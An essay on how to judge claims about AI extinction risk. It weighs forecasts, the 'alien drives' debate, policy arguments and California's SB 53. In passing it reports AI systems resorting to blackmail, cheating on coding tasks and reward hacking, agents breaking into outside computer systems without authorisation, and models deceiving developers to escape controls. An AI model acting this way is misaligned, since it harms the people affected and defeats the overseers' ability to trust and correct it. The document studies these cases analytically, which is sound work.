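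Optimists and pessimists can both be vague. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, about three-quarters of the conclusions across all topics depended on at least one premise the speaker left unstated. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 on average, against 5.47). But optimists can also make checkable claims. In the same interviews, Yann LeCun said that breakthroughs in AI would spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would gain a lasting decisive advantage, and that people's personal AI assistants would block attempts by other AIs to manipulate them. Either claim could prove false well before any catastrophe, which would weaken his case that the risks are manageable.

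Kokotajlo's reply therefore answers anyone who treats "unfalsifiable" as a refutation. A critic whose own view makes the same predictions as the pessimist's can't claim that the evidence favours it. But if the evidence so far fits both views equally well, it can't justify near-certainty in either.

### Alien drives or human ones

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. They say this could be because an AI deeply wants to help, or because it has stranger drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness in ordinary conditions, and that we need to look at unusual cases to tell the two apart. They list six kinds, including AIs that resorted to blackmail, cheated on programming tasks, or encouraged users' delusions, and say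 the list looks just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on it is distinctly human, so it supports a "human drives" theory instead.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors point out that Hitler was a real person and a real antisemite, so the behaviour is not alien. S.K. attributes the outburst to an xAI employee's instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. S.K. says almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler.

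The two sides are answering different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the theory of alien drives with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice, while Barnett and his co-authors compare it with the theory of human drives. The table shows what each of the three theories would have had to predict before the event.

| What we might observe | "It's easy to make AIs nice" | "Human drives" | "Alien drives" |
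|---|---|---|---|
| A popular chatbot does something its developers plainly did not want | Rare, and easily put right | Likely from time to time | Likely from time to time |
| It behaves like a recognisable kind of bad person | No prediction | Likely | Quite likely, because it learned from human writing |
| A mild instruction is enough to set it off | Unlikely | Likely only if the same instruction would set people off | Likely |
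| It shows a persistent preference found nowhere in human writing | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Likely |

Grok's outburst is evidence against the first theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, although one incident among so many users isn't very strong evidence. It does little to distinguish between the other two theories. Suppose a misbehaving chatbot would have a 90 per cent chance of resembling a human villain if its drives were human, and a 70 per cent chance if they were alien, because even an alien mind that had learned to write from human texts would probably misbehave in a human style. The resemblance is then only about 1.3 times as probable on the human theory, which would raise someone's confidence in that theory from 50 per cent to about 56.

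The third row is more promising because we can test it. Researchers could give the same mild instruction to many chatbots and to many people hired to write posts, and count how many of each turn into extremists. Before the test, someone who believes in human drives should predict similar numbers, and someone who believes in alien drives should predict many more chatbots than people. A defender of human drives could fairly object that Grok was only acting a part, as people also do, if they raised the objection before the results came in.

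S.K.'s example for the fourth row is the version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. This behavior is odd, but human writing contains plenty of mysticism about spirals, so a critic could claim that the model had picked up a human obsession. To get evidence from such cases, believers in alien drives would have to say beforehand what kind of preference would count as alien and where they expect to find it.

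Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper reply is that an AI's visible character tells us little about its drives. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of the supplement, says that a language model moves easily between personas, and that the important question is what machinery chooses among them. A humanlike persona would then be no evidence that the machinery choosing it is humanlike. Barnett and his co-authors answer that we could say the same about anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be planning to poison everybody, but without specific evidence we don't believe it.

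The comparison with the colleague is weaker than it looks. We trust the colleague because we know from long experience that people very rarely poison their offices, and because nobody trained the colleague for months to seem friendly. Friendly behaviour from an AI is weak evidence because developers trained it to behave that way, so we should expect it under either theory. Misbehaviour can be stronger evidence because the training was supposed to remove it. To this extent, Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently give more weight to bad behaviour than to good. But good behaviour in new and difficult situations still has to count as some evidence.

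Even if the tests settled whether AI motives are alien, we still wouldn't know whether AI will kill everyone. S.K. says that if AIs have human drives, making them safe could be as hard as stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and his co-authors are less worried, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* doubts both that AI motives must be alien and that alien motives must be fatal. AIs learn early from vast amounts of human writing, so they plausibly acquire human concepts such as honesty and harm. And an AI with strange motives could still be safe if it followed instructions safely and didn't pursue long-term aims of its own. The claim that AI motives are alien is therefore separate from the claim that they are deadly, and each needs its own predictions.

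### The unauthorised actions of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents (AIs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had done things nobody had authorised, including breaking into outside computer systems. Each side of the debate could say it had expected something like this.

Yudkowsky and Soares had said that AIs' drives only mostly coincide with what developers want, which implies that some AIs will do unwanted things. But their list of cases gives no rate or date for the next ones, and a theory on which AIs' preferences are practically impossible to predict could hardly have predicted these particular actions. Barnett and colleagues had said that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing AIs, such as reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They had also said that language models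 became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because developers found problems and fixed them. The incidents are some evidence against inferring from this that each new generation would cause less trouble, but Barnett and colleagues did not explicitly predict that, and they could describe the incidents as more problems to fix.

Reward hacking is also too old for either side to claim credit for predicting it. In 1998 researchers described a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because they had rewarded it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. If an agent in 2026 broke into a computer to do better at its assigned task, engineers who had never heard of Yudkowsky might have expected something similar, but they would be surprised by how capable the agent was and how far it went.

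Only a more specific prediction could have distinguished the theories. For example, Barnett's side might have predicted that developers would stop such break-ins within a year of the first one, and Yudkowsky's that new kinds would keep appearing as the agents became more capable. Neither the essay nor the list of cases contains a forecast this specific. The incidents count against any prediction that AI agents would stay within their permissions, but they leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved.

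### How much to ask of a claim

Barnett originally made this demand of people who are nearly certain, and it is strongest against them. Suppose a sceptic begins by giving AI a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The second column of the table shows how many times more probable the evidence would have to be if the warning is true than if it is false to bring her to the stated level of confidence. The third column shows how probable each step of the four-step argument from the discussion of Pascal's mugging would have to be, on average, to reach that level, given that the previous steps had happened.

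| Claimed chance of catastrophe | Strength of evidence needed, starting from 1% | Average probability of each of four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 times | 47% |
| 20% | 25 times | 67% |
| 80% | 396 times | 95% |
| 99% | 9,801 times | 99.7% |

Someone who began at 10 per cent would need less evidence, but the burden still grows quickly with confidence. To go from 5 per cent to 99, the believer must find evidence nearly 2,000 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false, and must be almost certain of every step in the argument.

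Some of the support can come from argument rather than observation. One of the essay's readers objected that if certain risks follow logically from a future machine, it is silly to reply that there is no empirical evidence for them. The reader also complained that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as a toy, although its purpose was only to show that the behaviour is possible. Both complaints are reasonable. But a valid argument gives its conclusion no more certainty than its premises have, and the premises here include claims about what gradient descent produces. Someone who is 99.7 per cent sure of such a claim should be able to correctly predict many things about current AIs that less confident people would get wrong.

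Yudkowsky has gone even higher, telling the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus (2025) recounts this in a book review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and calls such confidence premature. The absence of distinctive, successful predictions is a serious objection to a figure that high. But if it leaves 99.5 per cent unjustified, a reasonable estimate might still be 30 per cent or 3 per cent, depending on the other evidence.

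The demand has much less force against someone who says only that we cannot rule the catastrophe out. Kraus thinks that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and someone can reasonably believe there is such a chance without a detailed theory of how AIs acquire motives. That person needs some evidence for each step, but in the table's example the steps can be about as likely to fail as to happen. Barnett himself has put the chance of extinction this century below 20 per cent, a range that includes figures high enough to justify costly precautions. But the modest claim doesn't justify as much urgency as the confident one. A campaigner who calls for an immediate worldwide ban on the grounds that everyone will otherwise die, but says only "you can't rule it out" when asked for predictions, has changed the claim and should reconsider the ban as well.

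People who are nearly certain that nothing will go wrong face the same demand. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Barnett and colleagues, one reader gave less than a 0.001 per cent chance that a single AI would gain more power than all other AIs and humans combined within ten years. He called the figure just a guess, but endorsed it. To move from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, someone would need evidence about 1,000 times as probable if no AI will gain that much power as if one will. The good behaviour of today's chatbots is unlikely to be such strong evidence, since most people who fear a takeover also expected weak AIs to behave well.

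## The argument against basing policy on uncheckable forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone. They argue that although a private person can act on a guess, a government that uses one to restrict people must justify the restriction to those people. They don't mind others making such estimates, and they think the estimates may even help companies. Unlike Barnett's demand for predictions, their objection applies as much to an estimate of 3 per cent as to one of 99.

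### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. People can ignore published odds on the Kentucky Derby, but they have to obey a law, so a government that bases a law on a forecast owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from such models would have to give something up, and a minister who told them that experts put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would need to explain where that figure came from.

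Governments already restrict people for reasons that most people can't check. Few patients could judge the clinical trials that lead a regulator to reject a drug, but other specialists can, and they can object if the regulator has misread the data. The principle seems reasonable if it requires that independent people be able to examine the reasons, but it would be too strict if it required everyone to accept them.

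The principle is harder to apply when inaction also endangers people. If a company builds something that may kill its neighbours, the neighbours can demand a justification too, and a reasonable person can reject the belief that the thing is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions, whereas Price puts it on those who want to disregard the danger. Most countries apply something like the first rule to ordinary products and something like the second to medicines and nuclear reactors, where the maker must show in advance that the product is safe. Part of the dispute about AI is whether it is more like an ordinary product or more like a medicine or reactor.

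A government can sometimes justify a policy without estimating a probability. The judges in *Pfizer* upheld a ban without such an estimate because the Council could point to research on how resistance spreads. A government could defend a rule about AI in the same way, by describing a mechanism and the experiments that support it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against probability estimates offered without this kind of support.

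### Three ways to support a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by citing the frequency of past events, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They argue that all three methods fail for forecasts of extinction through AI.

Insurers use past events to estimate a driver's risk. Their estimates might vary by 20 per cent or so depending on which set of drivers they compare him with, and they can tolerate that. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, extends the method to events that seem unique. No country had ever left the euro when people feared that Greece would, but a forecaster could still count failed negotiations, or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this method for politics. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species,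 the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even a long record of past events may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of attacks falls smoothly as the number of deaths rises. Extending this trend to the whole human race gives terrorists a 3 in a billion chance of killing everyone in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the trend holds over a thousandfold range of deaths and would have to continue over a further ten-millionfold range. If it curved slightly downwards, the probability could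 be a thousand times smaller.

Astronomers also extrapolate, from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has observed. They can be more confident in doing so because an impact is a purely physical event. Researchers have used data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that an AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain, but this is much less certain than any assumption in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control.

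A forecaster without a theory can still divide the path to a disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities, but the steps are easy to get wrong. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50 per cent chance at each. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to overlook how the stages were connected, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones had a better than even chance in the later ones. Silver later acknowledged the error. Anyone who multiplies probabilities to argue that the risk from AI is high or low can make the same mistake.

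That leaves judgement, which varies widely from person to person. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasting records. The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. titotal reports that when the tournament's organisers asked college graduates for a percentage, the median answer was 2 per cent. When they mentioned rare events such as death by lightning and then asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Specialists may be less easily swayed, but the result shows that a percentage can mean very little when the person giving it has nothing to calculate it from.

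### Whether a track record would expose exaggeration

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may point to a good record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections tells us little about skill at predicting the effects of AI. They add that no record would expose someone who exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Both know every true probability. F always reports it, but G never reports less than 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. They estimate that each forecaster must answer about 100 million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F has a 95 per cent chance of scoring better.

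The first step in checking this is to find how much better F is on average. Let *ε* be G's floor of 0.01, and *p* the true probability. The two forecasts differ only when *p* is below *ε*. In that case G's expected Brier penalty is higher than F's by (*ε* − *p*)², and his expected logarithmic penalty is higher by approximately *p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + *ε* − *p*. Integrating from 0 to *ε* gives the average gap *D* over all questions:

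Brier: *D* = *ε*³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

logarithmic: *D* ≈ *ε*²/4 = 0.000025

Luck can easily hide gaps as small as these. If *V* is the variance of the difference between the two penalties on one question, F has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead after about

*N* = 2.7*V*/*D*²

questions. (The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 per cent in one tail of a bell curve.)

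Narayanan and Kapoor let F and G answer different questions, so *V* includes all the luck in both sets, such as the chance that G drew easier questions. For the logarithmic score, *V* is then 1/2 and *N* is about 2 billion; for the Brier score, *V* is 7/90 and *N* is about 2 trillion. Their figures are lower because they worked only to a rough order of magnitude, so on their assumptions the problem is, if anything, worse than they suggest.

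But people who compare forecasters usually give them the same questions. F and G then receive identical penalties on 99 questions in 100, and the luck in those questions cancels out. *V* falls to about *ε*²/4 for the logarithmic score and *ε*⁴/3 for the Brier score, which gives

logarithmic: *N* ≈ 2.7 × 4/*ε*² ≈ 110,000

Brier: *N* ≈ 2.7 × 3/*ε*² ≈ 80,000.

Only about one in a hundred of these questions contributes to *D* or *V*. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, *D* and *V* both become 100 times larger, so *N* becomes 100 times smaller.

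| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, published estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different for each forecaster, worked out above | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same for both | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same for both, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

We can check the last row by counting. The average true probability is half a per cent, so five or six of the 1,100 events should happen. G gave each event a 1 per cent probability, which implies eleven. The bell curve is a rough approximation when so few events happen, but the answer is clearly nearer a thousand than a hundred million.

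Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer events. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance and another who gives it one in a million. If the first also gave a 1 per cent chance to unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million, about 300 of those events would be enough to cast doubt on his figures, just as 300 safe launches would have cast doubt on the Shuttle engineers' estimate. If a forecaster gave such events a 1 in 10,000 chance instead, it would take about 30,000 of them to cast the same doubt.

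So the two are wrong that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has a thousand unrelated rare events that resemble extinction through AI. An organiser could use questions about volcanoes, coups and bank failures to catch forecasters who exaggerate every small risk, but not someone who exaggerates only about AI.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people become AI researchers partly out of a belief that AI can change the world, and many keen forecasters belong to circles that already worry about extinction. titotal adds that people can also overestimate a risk by trying to be modest. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5 per cent chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years, because 99 per cent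 confidence that it won't erupt seems arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because the people asking for restrictions bear the burden of evidence. That may be a fair rule for deciding when to compel people, but it is a poor way to estimate the probability. Someone who looks only for reasons an estimate is too high will conclude that any estimate is too high. The cautious adviser who reported 1 in 2,000 when her evidence supported 1 in 20,000 made the same mistake in the opposite direction.

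Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules reward high estimates. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent gets the best expected score by announcing the average, about 3.4 per cent, although her middle estimate is 0.1 per cent. They think the middle estimate may be closer to what she really believes. But the average is the right figure for deciding on a precaution, because if the three possibilities are equally likely, the disaster has about a 3.4 per cent chance of happening. A better criticism would be that the 10 per cent estimate may not deserve a third of the weight.

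### Why unreliable estimates do not support inaction

The 2024 essay ends by advising governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the danger were negligible. It also claims that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster. Readers asked how anyone could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. This is a good objection because the claim is itself a forecast, with no reference class, tested theory or track record to support it. A year later the two wrote only that limiting access to AI might make catastrophic risks worse.

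A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable is still making a choice, and the action threshold shows what that choice assumes about the risk. The billion-dollar precaution in the earlier example is worth taking if the risk is above 0.02 per cent. Both medians from the tournament are far above that, so the disagreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't affect the decision. It does affect the decision on the 100-billion-dollar version, because the threshold there is 2 per cent, which falls between the two medians. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that both groups may be wrong by a factor of thousands, but a minister who rejects even the billion-dollar precaution for that reason is assuming a risk below 0.02 per cent, and she owes the public an explanation of that figure too.

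Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus when she answered the essay, defends giving such figures to policy makers. She argues that everyone who discusses policy makes claims about the future, and that words like "negligible" hide how much people disagree. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to such phrases, their answers varied widely. Numbers can also mislead. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, but they could see the problem because she gave a number.

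Hickman also thinks numbers show how people would respond to new evidence. In her example, AI helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. One person had put the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of such an attack at 1 per cent. Another had put extinction at 10 per cent and the attack at 80 per cent. After the attack, the second person, who expected it, raises the extinction estimate only to 10.2 per cent, while the first raises it to 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule doesn't allow the first person's increase, because an event with a 1 per cent chance can make anything else at most 100 times more probable, which limits the new estimate to 1 in 10,000. In a way the error supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the estimate had moved from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

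Her best real case is the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, while published commentators contradicted each other. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows a crowd's estimate can be a useful summary of a confusing situation. But troops were visibly gathering and the answer came within weeks, whereas an extinction forecast for 2100 has neither advantage.

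### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their case against the probabilities and added that the costs and benefits of each policy are just as uncertain. Sometimes, they argued, we don't even know whether a measure would raise or lower the risk. They also distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends mostly on events that nobody can observe yet.

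They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals nobody intended, in the same category as the asteroid. The true risk may be zero, and research could help show whether it is. This is more hopeful than the 2024 essay, which said there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction through AI. But they don't expect research to bring the opposing camps to agreement.

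Since they reject cost-benefit calculations here, they ask governments to prefer policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, which protects people whether or not a would-be attacker has used AI. But their proposal that governments promote open models fails this test, since they acknowledge that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course, so they are in effect betting that superintelligence is not close.

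*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that the more "extraordinary" an intervention is, the more justification it needs. An intervention becomes more extraordinary with each of three features: it restricts people before any harm has appeared, it burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper doesn't reject all precaution, and it concedes that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. As a warning, it describes the American government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking. The example is apt but hand-picked, and the paper also mentions that people accepted wider police surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

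In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says existential threats are valid to worry about and that he is glad people research them. He expects AI to change the world over decades rather than months or years, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI's abilities change quickly but evidence about their dangers accumulates slowly, so a government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be useless, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. The second edition, published in February 2026, kept the idea. People on several sides of the dispute helped write the first edition, including Kapoor and Tamay Besiroglu, Barnett's co-author.

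In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) mainly warn against delay. They argue that governments that demand very strong evidence before regulating will systematically neglect some risks, and they note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI, has published an appeal titled *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. The firm's financial interest doesn't make the appeal wrong, and the tobacco comparison is imperfect, because smokers were already dying in numbers that doctors could count. But tobacco companies knew things about their products that the public didn't, and AI companies are in a similar position, so an objection from them that evidence is missing is weak if they have that evidence themselves.

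In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Casper and his co-authors start from the opposite worry but reach much the same conclusion. They say that governments that want evidence-based policy should first aim to make the risks easier to identify and study.

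Some invented figures show why people with different estimates might agree on this. The 100 billion dollar precaution halves the chance of a 10 trillion dollar loss, so it is worth taking if that chance is above 2 per cent. A regulator who puts the chance at 1 per cent should refuse it. Suppose that for 100 million dollars she can make companies report incidents. The reports have a 50 per cent chance of revealing a warning sign if the danger is real and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. A sign would raise her estimate to about 9 per cent, and she would then take the precaution. On average, waiting for the sign saves 25 billion dollars of losses and costs about 5.5 billion in precautions, so the reports are worth nearly 200 times their price.

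The result depends on her initial estimate of the danger. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 would raise his estimate to only about 0.1 per cent after seeing the same sign and would still refuse the precaution, so he would need some other reason to want the reports. And if the sign comes too late for the precaution to work, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects, the reports are useless to both of them for this purpose.

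### Laws that produce evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut their models down. Companies opposed it, as did scholars with no commercial stake. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of these scholars thought the state was exceeding its authority and justifying this with reasons that convinced only people who already shared the assumptions behind the bill. The governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law based on disclosure, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

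SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and to issue a report with each new frontier model. They may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers, and they must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If Barnett and Yudkowsky had each predicted how often this would happen, such reports would help show whose view of AI's motives was right.

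The law still compels people, but the government can justify it without estimating the probability of extinction. Hospitals and banks that use AI have ordinary reasons to want to know how it fails. The public also needs a better source than the current databases of AI incidents, which rely on news reports and so miss incidents that journalists don't hear about or don't find interesting. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor and the team behind *AI 2027* found more to agree on than their readers might expect. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor listed transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both camps support, and complained that the federal government had yet to act on them. Transformer's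 *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026) describes a draft federal bill with disclosure rules similar to California's.

Disclosure is weaker evidence when companies report on themselves. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which outsiders took part in testing, but it doesn't require them to hire any. An outside auditor could check whether a company follows its published methods, and a legal safe harbour would let independent researchers look for faults without fear of a lawsuit. Neither would reveal a danger that current systems show no sign of, so people who expect a sudden catastrophe can support these measures and still think they are far from enough.

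Evidence is also of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. Fist and Khan (2026) argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the United States should prepare now in case it has to slow AI research down, using measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. They are concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, partly to get early warning. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

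In a September 2026 post, Narayanan wrote that self-improvement in a fully closed loop, without people at enough points to oversee it, is arguably a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Nobody has seen such a loop cause a disaster, so a law against it would be a precaution by his definition and would have to meet his higher bar for precautions. He supports the idea by explaining that the loop would remove points at which people could notice and correct a mistake, without assigning a probability.

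## The argument that higher stakes call for stricter checking

Narayanan's higher bar applies to people who want to restrict others. Another argument applies to everyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe, including those who say it is too small to worry about. It accepts that a larger possible loss justifies acting on a lower probability, but holds that a lower threshold requires a more accurate estimate. Most people can tell whether a risk is above or below 1 in 2. Using a threshold of 1 in 5,000 requires telling a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 50,000, and few methods are that accurate. Even if a government is right to act on a small probability, it may therefore be wrong to accept the first estimate it receives, whether alarming or reassuring.

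### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses what we should believe when experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their estimate is the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. If the argument contains a mistake, the estimate no longer holds, and the chance of a mistake is usually far higher than one in a billion.

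Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

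The chance that the experts' argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their argument was wrong and the experts' risk figure should stand, the overall risk would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

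The other invented number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to defend, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what this number is for particle colliders, and rightly say that anyone who sets it very low needs an argument. Anyone who sets it at one in a thousand needs one too. As with the doubtful climate model, we are left with whatever we would have believed without the safety argument. Nobody has proved that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but we know of no way it could, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. We would have much more to worry about if the safety argument for a newly engineered virus failed.

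The correction raises very low estimates, which have almost no room to fall, and likewise lowers very high ones, which have almost no room to rise. Suppose an argument implies a 99.5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, but the argument has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed. If the chance of the disaster is 10 per cent when the argument is flawed, the overall chance is about 82 per cent.

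This differs from what the cautious adviser did when she raised her estimate because the possible loss was large. Ord and colleagues raise theirs because arguments often fail, which is evidence about the probability. The size of the loss only helps to decide whether the correction is worth the trouble. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is not, but an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths is. (On the *Challenger* figures, even a one in ten chance that the engineers were right and the managers wrong would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, five times the threshold for a delay.)

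### Errors of calculation, model and theory

To judge how likely a mistake is, Ord and colleagues look separately at an argument's calculations, its model of the situation, and the general theory behind the model. Their example of a calculation error is a spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. (They call it the Mars Climate Observer. It was the Mars Climate Orbiter, which rather supports their point.)

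Their example of a model error is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the energy from one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the total. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failure of theory. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat.

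A colleague who repeats a calculation will probably notice a confusion of units. Repeating the Castle Bravo calculation would only have confirmed the wrong prediction. To find the error, somebody would have had to build a separate model and compare it with the original. Kelvin's mistake was the hardest to find, because even the most careful use of the physics of his day would not have revealed it.

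Longer arguments have more opportunities for mistakes. One safety argument for a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 1 in 500 million a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times that limit.

### Strangelets at RHIC

That collider was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashes gold nuclei together. In July 1999, shortly before it started, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. He mentioned that the collider might produce "strangelets", but added that a disaster was not plausible. The law article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the public alarm to this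 reply.

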